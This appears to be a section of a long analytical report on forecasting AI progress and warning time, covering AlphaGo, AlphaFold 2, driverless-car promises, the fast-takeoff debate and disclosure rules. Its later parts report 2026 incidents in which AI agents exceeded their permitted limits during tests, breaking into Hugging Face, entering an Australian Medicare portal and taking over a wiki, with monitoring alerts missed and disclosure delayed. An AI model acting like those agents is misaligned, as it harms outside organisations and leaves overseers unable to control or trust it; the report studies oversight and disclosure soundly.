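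### New money and borrowed methods

A trend set by small teams is weak evidence of what a large team will achieve. Brundage proposed tracking the state of the art separately for small teams with modest hardware and large teams with much more. Comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes these two categories. He also wanted regular forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware, and thought that until someone made such forecasts, breakthroughs would seem more surprising than they should.

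A forecaster in 2014 might have said that programs would match the best humans in about 2018 if only hobbyists and academics worked on them, and in 2016 if a large company joined in. The forecaster would still have been uncertain about whether a company would join, which had little to do with Go. Coulom knew as much as anyone about Go programs, but he couldn't have used that knowledge to predict what Google would fund.

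This explanation fits Go very well and the MATH result fairly well, since few people had tried a large model on MATH before Google did. It fits proteins less well, because a few hundred researchers were already working on the problem and DeepMind's team was small, though it had far more computing power than any single rival. It hardly fits FrontierMath, because the scores that the traders were extrapolating already came from the largest laboratories.

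The methods also often came from outside the field. Convolutional networks had worked well on photographs before anyone used them for Go positions or protein contacts, and attention came from language processing. Specialists tend to base their forecasts on the methods they know, which is why Hsu dismissed Monte Carlo search and AlQuraishi expected that fine detail would need physics.

Unfamiliar methods can explain only some of the misses. Coulom gave his estimate seven months before the first strong results with neural networks in Go, so unfamiliarity is a reasonable explanation for his. But the people who were astonished by AlphaGo in January 2016 had had access to those results for over a year. Unfamiliarity cannot explain AlQuraishi's miss either, because he had built an end-to-end program for predicting protein structure himself.

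### Measures that stretch and squeeze

Progress in Go looks slow or sudden depending on where you start measuring. Grace counts more than 30 years from the level of a human beginner, which programs had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. The last part, from strong amateur play to a win over Lee Sedol, took less than four years, and most people paid attention only to that part.

Grace's end date is a year later than the Lee match because she asks when a program was better than the best player alive. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, but three games prove little. Her argument relies on a version announced that October, which won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of

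$$400 \log_{10}\frac{89}{11} \approx 363 \text{ points}$$

The October version was 363 points stronger than the May version, so even if the May version was only strong enough to win 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the October version would have been his equal. By this standard Yamashita was two years early instead of one. The 363-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the old rate, but the two versions appeared five months apart.

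Programs can pass through the human range even faster in other games. Brundage found that programs for old Atari video games were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, their median score was well above the human level, and their mean score was about six times the human level. The mean was higher because the programs had extremely high scores in a few games.

Percentages also distort progress because they can't go below 0 or above 100. Test designers often convert a score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no such limits. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from 13 per cent to 38, 88 and then 97.6. In percentage points the steps are 25, 50 and about 10, so progress seems to jump and then nearly stop. In log-odds they are 1.4, 2.5 and 1.7. The middle step is still the largest, partly because of the corrected answer key, but the last step is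 now larger than the first. A forecaster who had worked in log-odds would have given more weight to a score above 80 per cent, but not to reaching it within five weeks.

### What secrecy can explain

DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result private for 110 days. The AlphaFold 2 team was confident for perhaps ten months before the public heard, and Google's Olympiad team was confident for a week at most. None of these delays is long enough to explain why forecasts were off by seven or eight years. When Coulom spoke to Wired in May 2014 and AlQuraishi wrote his post in December 2018, the laboratories had no finished result to hide.

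DeepMind's staff did have something more useful for forecasting, a series of private measurements of their Go program's strength. Anybody at Hassabis's talk in Cambridge could learn roughly how strong the program was, but only the staff knew how strong it had been three months earlier, and therefore how fast it was improving.

### Whether insiders foresee or observe early

Hassabis named his date 13 months ahead, when the program was at about British 3 dan, some six stones weaker than Lee Sedol. No other insider in the table was confident so far from the goal. But he too may have been extrapolating a trend. The program went on to gain nearly four stones in eight months, about half a stone a month, and at that rate six stones take a year. He could not have known the later rate in February, but if the program had been improving about as fast before the talk, a straight line through DeepMind's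 private results would have led to early 2016.

No comparable early statement exists for AlphaFold 2. In 2018 Hassabis asked for a decision on whether the team would solve the problem or move on, and neither Jumper nor Saplakoglu reports that anyone named a year for solving it. The researchers became confident only in early 2020, when their program already did most of what they were predicting.

At OpenAI, people with access to unpublished work still disagreed about the Olympiad two months beforehand. Alexander Wei, unusually, made forecasts both as an outsider and as an insider. He expected too little of programs as a student in 2021 and again in his first week at the company. His forecast improved only when he was working on the model and it began to produce good proofs.

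On this evidence, insiders mostly see results before others do. They get between a few weeks and about a year of extra notice, nearly always after they have a working prototype. On questions that no prototype could answer, they forecast no better than anyone else. In late 2015, for example, Hassabis thought full AI was many decades away.

### Correcting for the laboratories that failed

Even this modest advantage may be exaggerated, because journalists interview the winners. Suppose 25 laboratories each say privately that they will reach some goal within two years, and five succeed. Reporters later hear about the forecast from four of the five successes, but from only two of the 20 failures. In the published stories, four forecasts in six came true, while the real figure is one in five.

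The same filter applies to plans. In February 2016, at a conference that Brundage attended, Hassabis said that DeepMind intended to try training AlphaGo entirely by self-play, without human games. Brundage thought it was too soon to say whether this could work, and the October 2017 version showed that it could. This is a good example of an insider's plan that others wrote down in advance, but few people would look up the conference remark if the plan had failed.

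A fair test needs forecasts that became public when developers made them, whatever happened next. Driverless cars supply plenty.

| Developer and date | Promise or goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson of Google, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son should not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Waymo, which took over Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
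| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver at the end of 2017 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service in 2021 | No such service in 2021; Argo AI, the company Ford was backing to build the system, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Postponed in July 2019; the company stopped funding driverless taxis in December 2024 |
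| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million driverless taxis in 2020 | None in 2020; Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

All these people were insiders with working prototypes, and all were too optimistic. Urmson came closest, if a service in one part of one metropolitan area counts. By the end of 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and planned to open in more cities in 2026. This was about five years later than many of the promises, and the service was much smaller than was promised in most cases. These examples show that an insider with a prototype can be badly wrong, but they are not a random sample, since famous failures are easy to remember.

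In the 2021 discussion, Shulman pointed out that regulators had been enthusiastic about self-driving cars with humanlike accident rates, and that Waymo did not yet seem to have reached those rates, though regulation is a common excuse for the delay. Yudkowsky was struck that nobody had built new cities with fences and electronic gates, where cars that could handle 99 per cent of situations might have worked.

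### How an outsider could have told the difference

In the spring of 2015, someone comparing Hassabis's and Urmson's forecasts would have learned more by asking how each man would know the job was finished than by asking who had a prototype, which would not have distinguished the two. A Go program is finished when it wins a match. DeepMind could play thousands of test games overnight, a loss did no harm, and a program that blundered in one game out of ten could still be the best in the world.

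A car has to be safe in situations that almost never occur. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of covering *m* hundred million miles without a death would be about

$$e^{-1.1\,m}$$

which falls to 5 per cent at *m* ≈ 2.7. A developer would therefore need some 270 million miles without a death to be reasonably sure that its cars were no worse than people. Until then, neither insiders nor outsiders could measure the remaining distance on the scale that mattered most. In Go, the distance was six stones, and anyone could look it up.

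Hassabis also made a narrower claim than the car companies did. He predicted that one program would play well, while they predicted a product, which needs factories, permits and customers as well as a working system. Some of the companies were also speaking to investors who wanted a date. DeepMind benefited from seeming ambitious too, but it was not selling Go programs.

These differences would have justified taking Hassabis more seriously than Musk, but not believing the 2016 date specifically, because that date depended on a rate of improvement that outsiders could not see. Two public tests three months apart would have been enough to reveal it. At half a stone a month, the program would have risen by one and a half grades between tests, six times the old rate, and even a rough ranking on a Go server would have shown that.

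### What the jumps suggest about fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Christiano drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo about how suddenly AI would surpass humans. Both expected AI to far exceed human ability eventually, but they disagreed about whether this would happen through a fast takeoff, meaning very rapidly and with little visible build-up. Christiano proposed that a takeoff would count as slow if world output doubled over some four-year period, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look fairly normal until some system crossed a threshold, after which it would be too late to measure anything.

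On the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Yudkowsky wrote that it refuted the idea that everything stays on a smooth trend. He said he had already told people privately that a sharp jump in Go by a neural network would be a warning sign. He also took DeepMind's paper to show that the result came at least ten years ahead of the trend, but the paper said only that people thought the feat was a decade away. The result was two or three years ahead of the actual trend.

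His better argument, which does not depend on that number, is that small additions to a technology can produce a large change in what it does. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, and its predecessors are easy to find in hindsight, but none of them was a Go program almost as good as AlphaGo. AlphaFold 2 is the stronger example. The first AlphaFold was a clear forerunner, but biologists could not use it in place of an experiment, as they often could with AlphaFold 2. Many of the ideas in AlphaFold 2 had precedents, but no rival had combined them into a system nearly as good.

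For the last step, to AI that improves itself, Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons produces *k* times as many in the next, the number after *n* generations is proportional to *k*ⁿ. After 10,000 generations,

$$0.999^{10000} \approx 0.00005, \qquad 1.001^{10000} \approx 22{,}000$$

In a nuclear chain reaction, a change of 0.2 per cent in *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, separates a reaction that dies out from one that explodes. If AI research works like this, a system slightly worse than the decisive one might have almost no effect, and people would have no chance to practise their response before the decisive one arrived.

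Christiano replied that Go programs improved suddenly because hardly anyone had been funding work on them. He estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, and that one of those stones came from extra computing power. On the old trend of one stone a year, it arrived only slightly early. He argued that a field can jump like this once, when a large company takes over from lone programmers, but not when companies already spend billions on it, because others will have found the easy improvements. He expected jumps to become rarer and smaller as the money at stake grew, and he expected AI that could transform the world to attract more money than anything before it. Shulman agreed with him about Go, and added that software had rarely made ten years' progress in one year, and even more rarely on measures that matter in large markets.

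Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked handicap stones after the fact because they made the curve look smooth. The stone-a-year trend was in print by 2013, so this objection fails. But Christiano's own figures gave Yudkowsky a better one. He put DeepMind's self-taught program of 2017 about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, against an old trend of some 200 points a year:

$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead}$$

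He lowered his estimate to account for faster hardware and for the inflated ratings that games between versions of one program tend to produce, but still settled on about ten years. Programs reached the human champion's level nearly on schedule, then improved far faster than the earlier trend. "A decade early" is therefore a fair description of AlphaGo's successor, which came a year and a half later, but not of AlphaGo itself in 2016.

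Christiano said less about AlphaFold 2. He did not know how many people worked on protein structure and guessed that the result was worth fairly little. In general, he would be surprised if a modest research budget produced something worth many times its cost. The protein field was small compared with the industries he had in mind, but it had many more researchers than computer Go. Judged by when programs crossed the thresholds, the two jumps were about equally early, which counts slightly against the idea that jumps shrink as more people enter a field. The ten-year lead of 2017 counts in favour of that idea, since by that measure the larger jump came in the field with fewer people, but two cases are too few to settle the question.

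Critics of Christiano found a problem with the word "field". After any jump, a defender can say that few people were working on that particular problem, even if the wider field was crowded. Yudkowsky and Christiano had this dispute in November 2021 over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. By one estimate, it needed a quarter as much experience as its predecessor. Yudkowsky thought this came close to refuting Christiano, who answered that few people had worked on learning from so little play and that gains of two to four times a year were normal in that area. Both of Christiano's claims may be true, but his reply would be more convincing if someone had counted the researchers before the result.

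Yudkowsky's side has a similar gap in its evidence. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps in technology have been uncommon, which supports Christiano. But it excludes cases where a measure first rises above zero, since this must happen once for everything that starts at zero. Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons, such as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, are of this kind. The low base rate therefore does not refute him, but his examples also do not show that a technology already in wide use will make a sudden jump.

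### Observations that would separate the two views

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Christiano later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30 per cent. The gradual takeoff he described would also be fast by ordinary standards. He imagined AI's output doubling every year until AI took over the research, after which it would double in six months, then in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the doublings after that point would fit into 12 months, unless shortages of hardware or energy slowed them.

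In the years before that, both men expected most measured trends to continue most of the time, so they struggled to find anything to bet on. Their Olympiad forecasts differed only by a factor of two. They considered betting on the income from OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, which Christiano expected to grow smoothly and Yudkowsky thought might grow in jumps. But income also depends on competitors and on how fast programmers change their habits.

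Shulman gave the clearest test. He would accept Yudkowsky's view if error rates on automatic programming, or on problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, suddenly began to fall faster. This would have to result from one local discovery much more important than the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), without a matching increase in computing power or data. Yudkowsky agreed that such sudden changes were more likely on his own view, though he did not predict any within three years.

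The rise in mathematics scores since then does not meet this condition as it stands. The scores are percentages on a test whose answer key changed, and the laboratories have published too little about computing power and training data for outsiders to tell whether the rise came from a discovery or a larger budget. Christiano also said he would be troubled if a small group in a neglected area produced an AI application of great economic value before well-funded teams that were trying to do the same thing. AlphaGo had no well-funded rivals until Facebook's two researchers joined in, and AlphaFold 2 had many rivals but no large market.

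## How much warning outsiders get

In February 2015 Demis Hassabis told a public audience that Go would be solved, in AI terms, by about 2016, but most of the Go players who discussed his prediction online did not believe him. That October AlphaGo beat a professional, but DeepMind had not yet told outsiders, so they missed this warning too.

A warning has to pass through four steps to be of any use. The developer learns what a system can do and tells someone outside, who then has to believe it and act. Time lost in the first three steps leaves less for the fourth:

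$$W = T - (t_{\text{learn}} + t_{\text{tell}} + t_{\text{believe}})$$

Here *T* is the time from the first evidence of a capability until it is in use, and *W* is the warning time. A warning comes early enough if *W* is longer than the time people need to respond.

AlphaGo's last game against Fan Hui took place 152 days before its first game against Lee Sedol. DeepMind kept the result private for 110 days, until its paper came out, which left outsiders 42 days' warning. Anyone who still expected Lee to win after reading the paper, as Jonathan Schaeffer did, lost those 42 days as well. The February forecast could have given almost 13 months' warning, but people lost nearly all of that time because they didn't believe it.

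### From knowing to telling

The second step is the easiest to measure, because the developers or journalists have usually published both dates.

| What the developer had | When | When outsiders heard | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui | 9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | 110 days |
| AlphaFold 2's predictions for CASP14 | May to July 2020 | 30 November 2020 | 4 to 7 months |
| Deep Think's Olympiad answers | 14 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 7 days |
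| Evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 1 day |
| A record that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | At least 29 days |

The AlphaFold 2 lag was the longest, but it gave CASP's assessors time to check the predictions, so biologists had good reason to believe the result when it came out. AlphaGo's 110-day lag also included a review by the journal Nature. Such checks delay the news, but they can make up for some of the delay because people believe the news sooner once they hear it.

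In his talk, by contrast, Hassabis told people at once but gave them little they could check. Matthews, who reported the talk, hoped to judge the program from personal experience at some point. By October, Hassabis had the evidence but was only hinting at it. Besides the "surprise" about Go, he told De Toffoli that "some other big announcements" would come in a few months, but didn't name a subject.

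Outsiders do not always get much warning, even when the lag is short. Laboratories had seven and a half months to prepare for AlphaFold 2 between its announcement and DeepMind's release of the code in July 2021. OpenAI gave much less notice of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level on OpenAI's own scale. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

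That gave outsiders 27 days of warning, and they might have had less. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices. These dates measure the warning time, but the disclosure lag is unknown because they don't show when OpenAI's staff first suspected that Astra might be so capable.

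### When the developer is not the first to know

Each lag in the table starts when the developer had the information, but two incidents in 2026 showed that developers can themselves learn late. Both involved agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

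OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out about the attack, but that was a week after the attack peaked and four days after the victim announced it. Outsiders discovered the intrusion before OpenAI's own staff, who had access to the agents' records.

According to Axios, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents going beyond their permitted limits about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, 23 days before the company identified its agents as the intruders. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The decision may have been more reasonable than it now looks, since nobody has said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless.

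The second case is unusually well documented because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened after an agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, received OpenAI's email in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. The delays, in Australian time, were as follows:

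| Step | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the entry of 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35½ hours |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 4 days |

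Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a total of 84 days for the first two steps, counting from the American date of the entry, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the total is 83 days.

The government was not quick either. Tom's Hardware reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it tended to attract hoaxes. But OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days between the entry and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it. The company found the case in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The difficulty of finding one incident among so many helps explain the first 54 days, but not the next 29.

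Some cases became public only because outsiders reported them. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. NDTV adds that OpenAI acknowledged other incidents, including one at the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

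The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI as also having reported similar incidents months late. Delays can be measured only for incidents that somebody noticed, so the measured delays probably make the first step look shorter than it usually is.

### What a delay hides

Developers keep improving their systems while outsiders wait to hear about them. If a measured capability doubles every *D* months, then during a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

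$$2^{L/D}$$

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of task the best programs complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. With *D* rounded to four months, that length grows by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.9, during a lag of 110 days, or 3.6 months. When outsiders hear of a program that can complete two-hour tasks, the laboratory may already have one that can complete tasks of nearly four hours.

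| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (Deep Think) | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 84 days (Medicare, as reported) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 110 days (Fan Hui) | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 months (AlphaFold 2, from when the team was confident) | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The last two rows are hypothetical, since neither Go nor protein prediction had a doubling time of this kind. They show how much progress outsiders would miss if the same delays occurred at the rates in the table.

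Outsiders who know both the rate and the lag can estimate what the laboratory has now by multiplying what they last saw by the growth expected over the lag. Secrecy mainly hides changes in the rate. Suppose outsiders assume a doubling time of four months, but it has fallen to two. After 3.6 months the capability has grown by a factor of 2^1.8, or about 3.5, while they have allowed for a factor of only 1.9.

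Public Go programs were gaining about one stone a year, so a programmer who heard of the Fan Hui result 110 days late and adjusted for the delay at that rate would have added about 0.3 stones to their estimate of AlphaGo's strength. If AlphaGo kept gaining half a stone a month, as it had for most of 2015, the right correction was 1.8 stones.

The formula does not measure danger. A program that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and some capabilities may do little harm until they pass a threshold. In that case, the danger depends on whether the program crosses the threshold during the delay.

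### Whether people would recognise a warning

A prompt and accurate warning is useless if nobody believes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event will ever convince everyone that researchers are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at practically any mental task. He was replying to people who proposed to wait for a clear sign before working on AGI's risks.

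He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student alone reported it 75 per cent of the time, but only three of eight groups of three did so. If group members had acted as independently as lone students, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been

$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98$$

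Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is very large. When two of the three people were actors pretending not to care, the real participant reported the smoke 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish, so they try to seem calm, and then take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

He argued that a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that worked like an alarm, because people could always dispute what a result meant. He thought AlphaGo might be one of those signs, since its methods were more general than Deep Blue's. But nobody could say how often a win at Go came ten years before AGI, because nobody had watched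 a thousand civilisations develop AI.

Yudkowsky's historical examples suggest that even insiders may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi said he was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said, between those two events, that net power from fission was fifty years off, but admitted he had lost the citation.

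Both examples are weaker evidence than they look. The Wright story comes from Wilbur's account in a 1908 speech, by which time his mistake made a good anecdote. Fermi's 90 per cent left a 10 per cent chance that he was wrong, and events with that probability do happen. The examples also include only insiders who were too pessimistic, whereas insiders at the driverless-car companies were too optimistic.

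A commenter on the essay showed why a forecast can stay wrong until the last moment without anyone having reasoned badly. Roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before each roll, the expected number of further rolls is

$$\frac{1}{1/20} = 20$$

This is true even just before the 1 appears. If a breakthrough depends on an idea that could come at any time, a sensible forecaster will keep giving the same answer until somebody has the idea.

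Go was different because the remaining distance was measurable. Yudkowsky wrote that people without access to the leading project could rarely time a development more than a year or two ahead. Hiroshi Yamashita did better with his 2011 trend line. But his forecast supports Yudkowsky's second argument, that even if someone gets the timing right, other people have no way to pick that forecast out from all the others.

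Yudkowsky also doubted that most forecasts of distant AGI came from any model of progress. At a conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 to 90 per cent on a language test. (Hassabis was there, and Yudkowsky joked that he would have had DeepMind do anything insufficiently impossible.)

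His other evidence is a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Others, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave 44 years. Commenters pointed out that the first group had just answered questions about a series of individual occupations, which may have made their final estimate later. This makes the gap less absurd, but the gap still suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

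Grace (2021) wrote the most detailed reply. She agreed with about half of the essay and tentatively accepted that people are less cautious when others are watching. But she doubted that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm added, the participant surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where customers had been unusually reluctant to leave. She said she could not tell whether the alarm had sounded early enough to save them.

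Much of this evidence is thin. It includes two videos and a month's worth of tweets about people ignoring alarms, and people seldom tweet about leaving a building normally. Still, it shows that alarms sometimes fail to make people leave, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's explanation. If you know that others sometimes ignore alarms, you can't conclude from hearing one that everyone agrees it is time to go.

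Grace thought that concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her article, says her main objection to the fire alarm picture is that it is "too discrete". She thought fear of embarrassment slows people down but does not stop them, so making early concern less embarrassing is more useful than looking for a decisive signal.

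The reaction to AlphaGo fits Grace's account fairly well. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation, for example, was shocked by the challenge at first but came to put the odds at even as she learned more. The events of September 2026 partly support both writers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. NDTV reported that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue rapid development and that President Trump dismissed the warnings. Influential people had stopped treating concern as embarrassing, as Grace expected, but the incidents had not produced the agreement that a fire alarm would need.

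### Duties to report

Laws can shorten the second step by setting a deadline for telling a government. The table shows the main rules, with OpenAI's voluntary scheme for comparison. The last column applies the four-month doubling time to each deadline.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline | Growth hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 1.09, or 1.01 |
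| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Normally every 3 months | Up to 1.7 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 1.02 |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| OpenAI's own scheme, September 2026 | Simpler cases of misbehaviour by its models | 6 or 12 business days | 1.05 to 1.10 |
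| OpenAI's own scheme | Complex cases | None | No limit |

The quarterly summaries are the most important source of warning because they cover models the company has not released. If a company used such a model for months before selling it, California officials should hear of serious risks during that time. The EU's AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training computation. Officials can learn from this notice that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

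All the incident deadlines start only when the developer knows of an incident. In the Medicare case, they could have shortened the 29 days after the developer knew, but not the 54 days before. The definitions also exclude some incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A visit to a statistics portal would probably not qualify.

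OpenAI announced its scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports. "Misalignment" means behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits set for a model. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to publish it and how much to investigate it first.

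Cases that affect other organisations tend to go on the track without a deadline. The Korea Times reports that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on that track, and Tom's Hardware thought the same rule would explain why the six reports left out the Medicare case. OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice of such cases "as soon as possible". It therefore promises speed only for the simpler cases, and sets no date for those that outsiders most need to hear about. Before the scheme existed, even the simpler cases took a long time to be disclosed. The Indian Express describes one from October 2025 that OpenAI disclosed 11 months later.

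Some of this secrecy is justified, because publicly announcing a website's weakness shows attackers where to look. A developer should normally tell the owner first and wait for a repair before telling the public, but this is no reason to delay telling the owner. Companies also worry that reports on unreleased models will show rivals what is possible. SB 53 addresses this by exempting the reports from public records requests. Officials may therefore have a warning that the public lacks, and independent forecasters cannot use it to correct their estimates.

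SB 53 places these duties mainly on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a quarterly summary is cheap. Reading the reports may cost more than writing them. Suppose an agency receives 200 reports, two of them serious, and its staff escalate 90 per cent of the serious ones and 5 per cent of the rest. On average, they will escalate 1.8 serious reports and 9.9 others, so only about 15 per cent of escalated cases will be serious. If that leads managers to ignore escalated cases, shorter deadlines will not help much. Staff reading the Australian inbox had already come to expect hoaxes.

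### Evaluators inside the laboratory and tests before release

Shortening the first step requires someone to look for problems before anyone reports them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that laboratories let independent evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who could search test records and measure unreleased models might notice what the staff had missed, and outsiders would have more reason to believe them than to believe the company.

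The Hugging Face case gives a limited idea of how this might work. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, about 1,300 records of its agents' activity. Forlini reports that their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI found out, and corrected a common account of why the agents had attacked. But the researchers were asked to study only 7 to 13 July, so they could not judge for themselves whether OpenAI should have acted on the earlier signs. They also started work after the event, whereas embedded evaluators would already be in place.

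Evaluators with this access are effectively insiders, and if they sign agreements that forbid them to speak, outsiders will get no extra warning. Laboratories have a fair interest in keeping their methods secret. Evaluators could respect that by publishing measurements of what a model can do, and how fast that is changing, without explaining how it works. Evaluators would still need the right to tell a government about a serious risk without the laboratory's permission. Even with access, they might fail to foresee a result, as Noam Brown's sceptical colleague at OpenAI did before the Olympiad.

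Government testing before release makes results easier for officials to believe, because they do not have to take the developer's word for them, but other people may not be warned in time. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported findings from tests on a pre-release version of the model. The AI Security Institute published those findings on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The British government may have known much earlier, but a hospital or bank that relied on the published findings got no warning before the release began.

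Tests also take time that a company may not want to give, and they can miss an ability that users later discover, as biologists did when they found that AlphaFold 2 could predict how pairs of proteins fit together. Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. If governments could test models during training instead of shortly before release, they would have longer to respond, but the models would still be changing.

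### Regular forecasts and time to act

Forecasting panels can make a surprising claim easier to judge, though they cannot reveal a private result. If experts had already been making the regular forecasts that Brundage later proposed, Hassabis's audience in 2015 could have seen how far his date was from the range they expected and what would have to be true for him to be right. The prizes in Steinhardt's contest were small, so cost is a weak objection to running such panels.

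A panel's poor record is a more serious problem. Experts who keep underestimating progress can make a correct warning look extreme, and a panel that overestimates it will raise false alarms. Panels could reduce both risks by publishing their past errors with each new forecast and polling their members again soon after a major result. The other measures would also help, since a panel that regularly saw test results from unreleased models could extrapolate from a trend closer to the laboratory's own.

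OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. A panel that wanted to forecast the number of incidents would need that rate, or at least a count of the tests behind the reports. For now, an increase in published incidents could mean that models are behaving worse, or that companies are looking harder or disclosing more.

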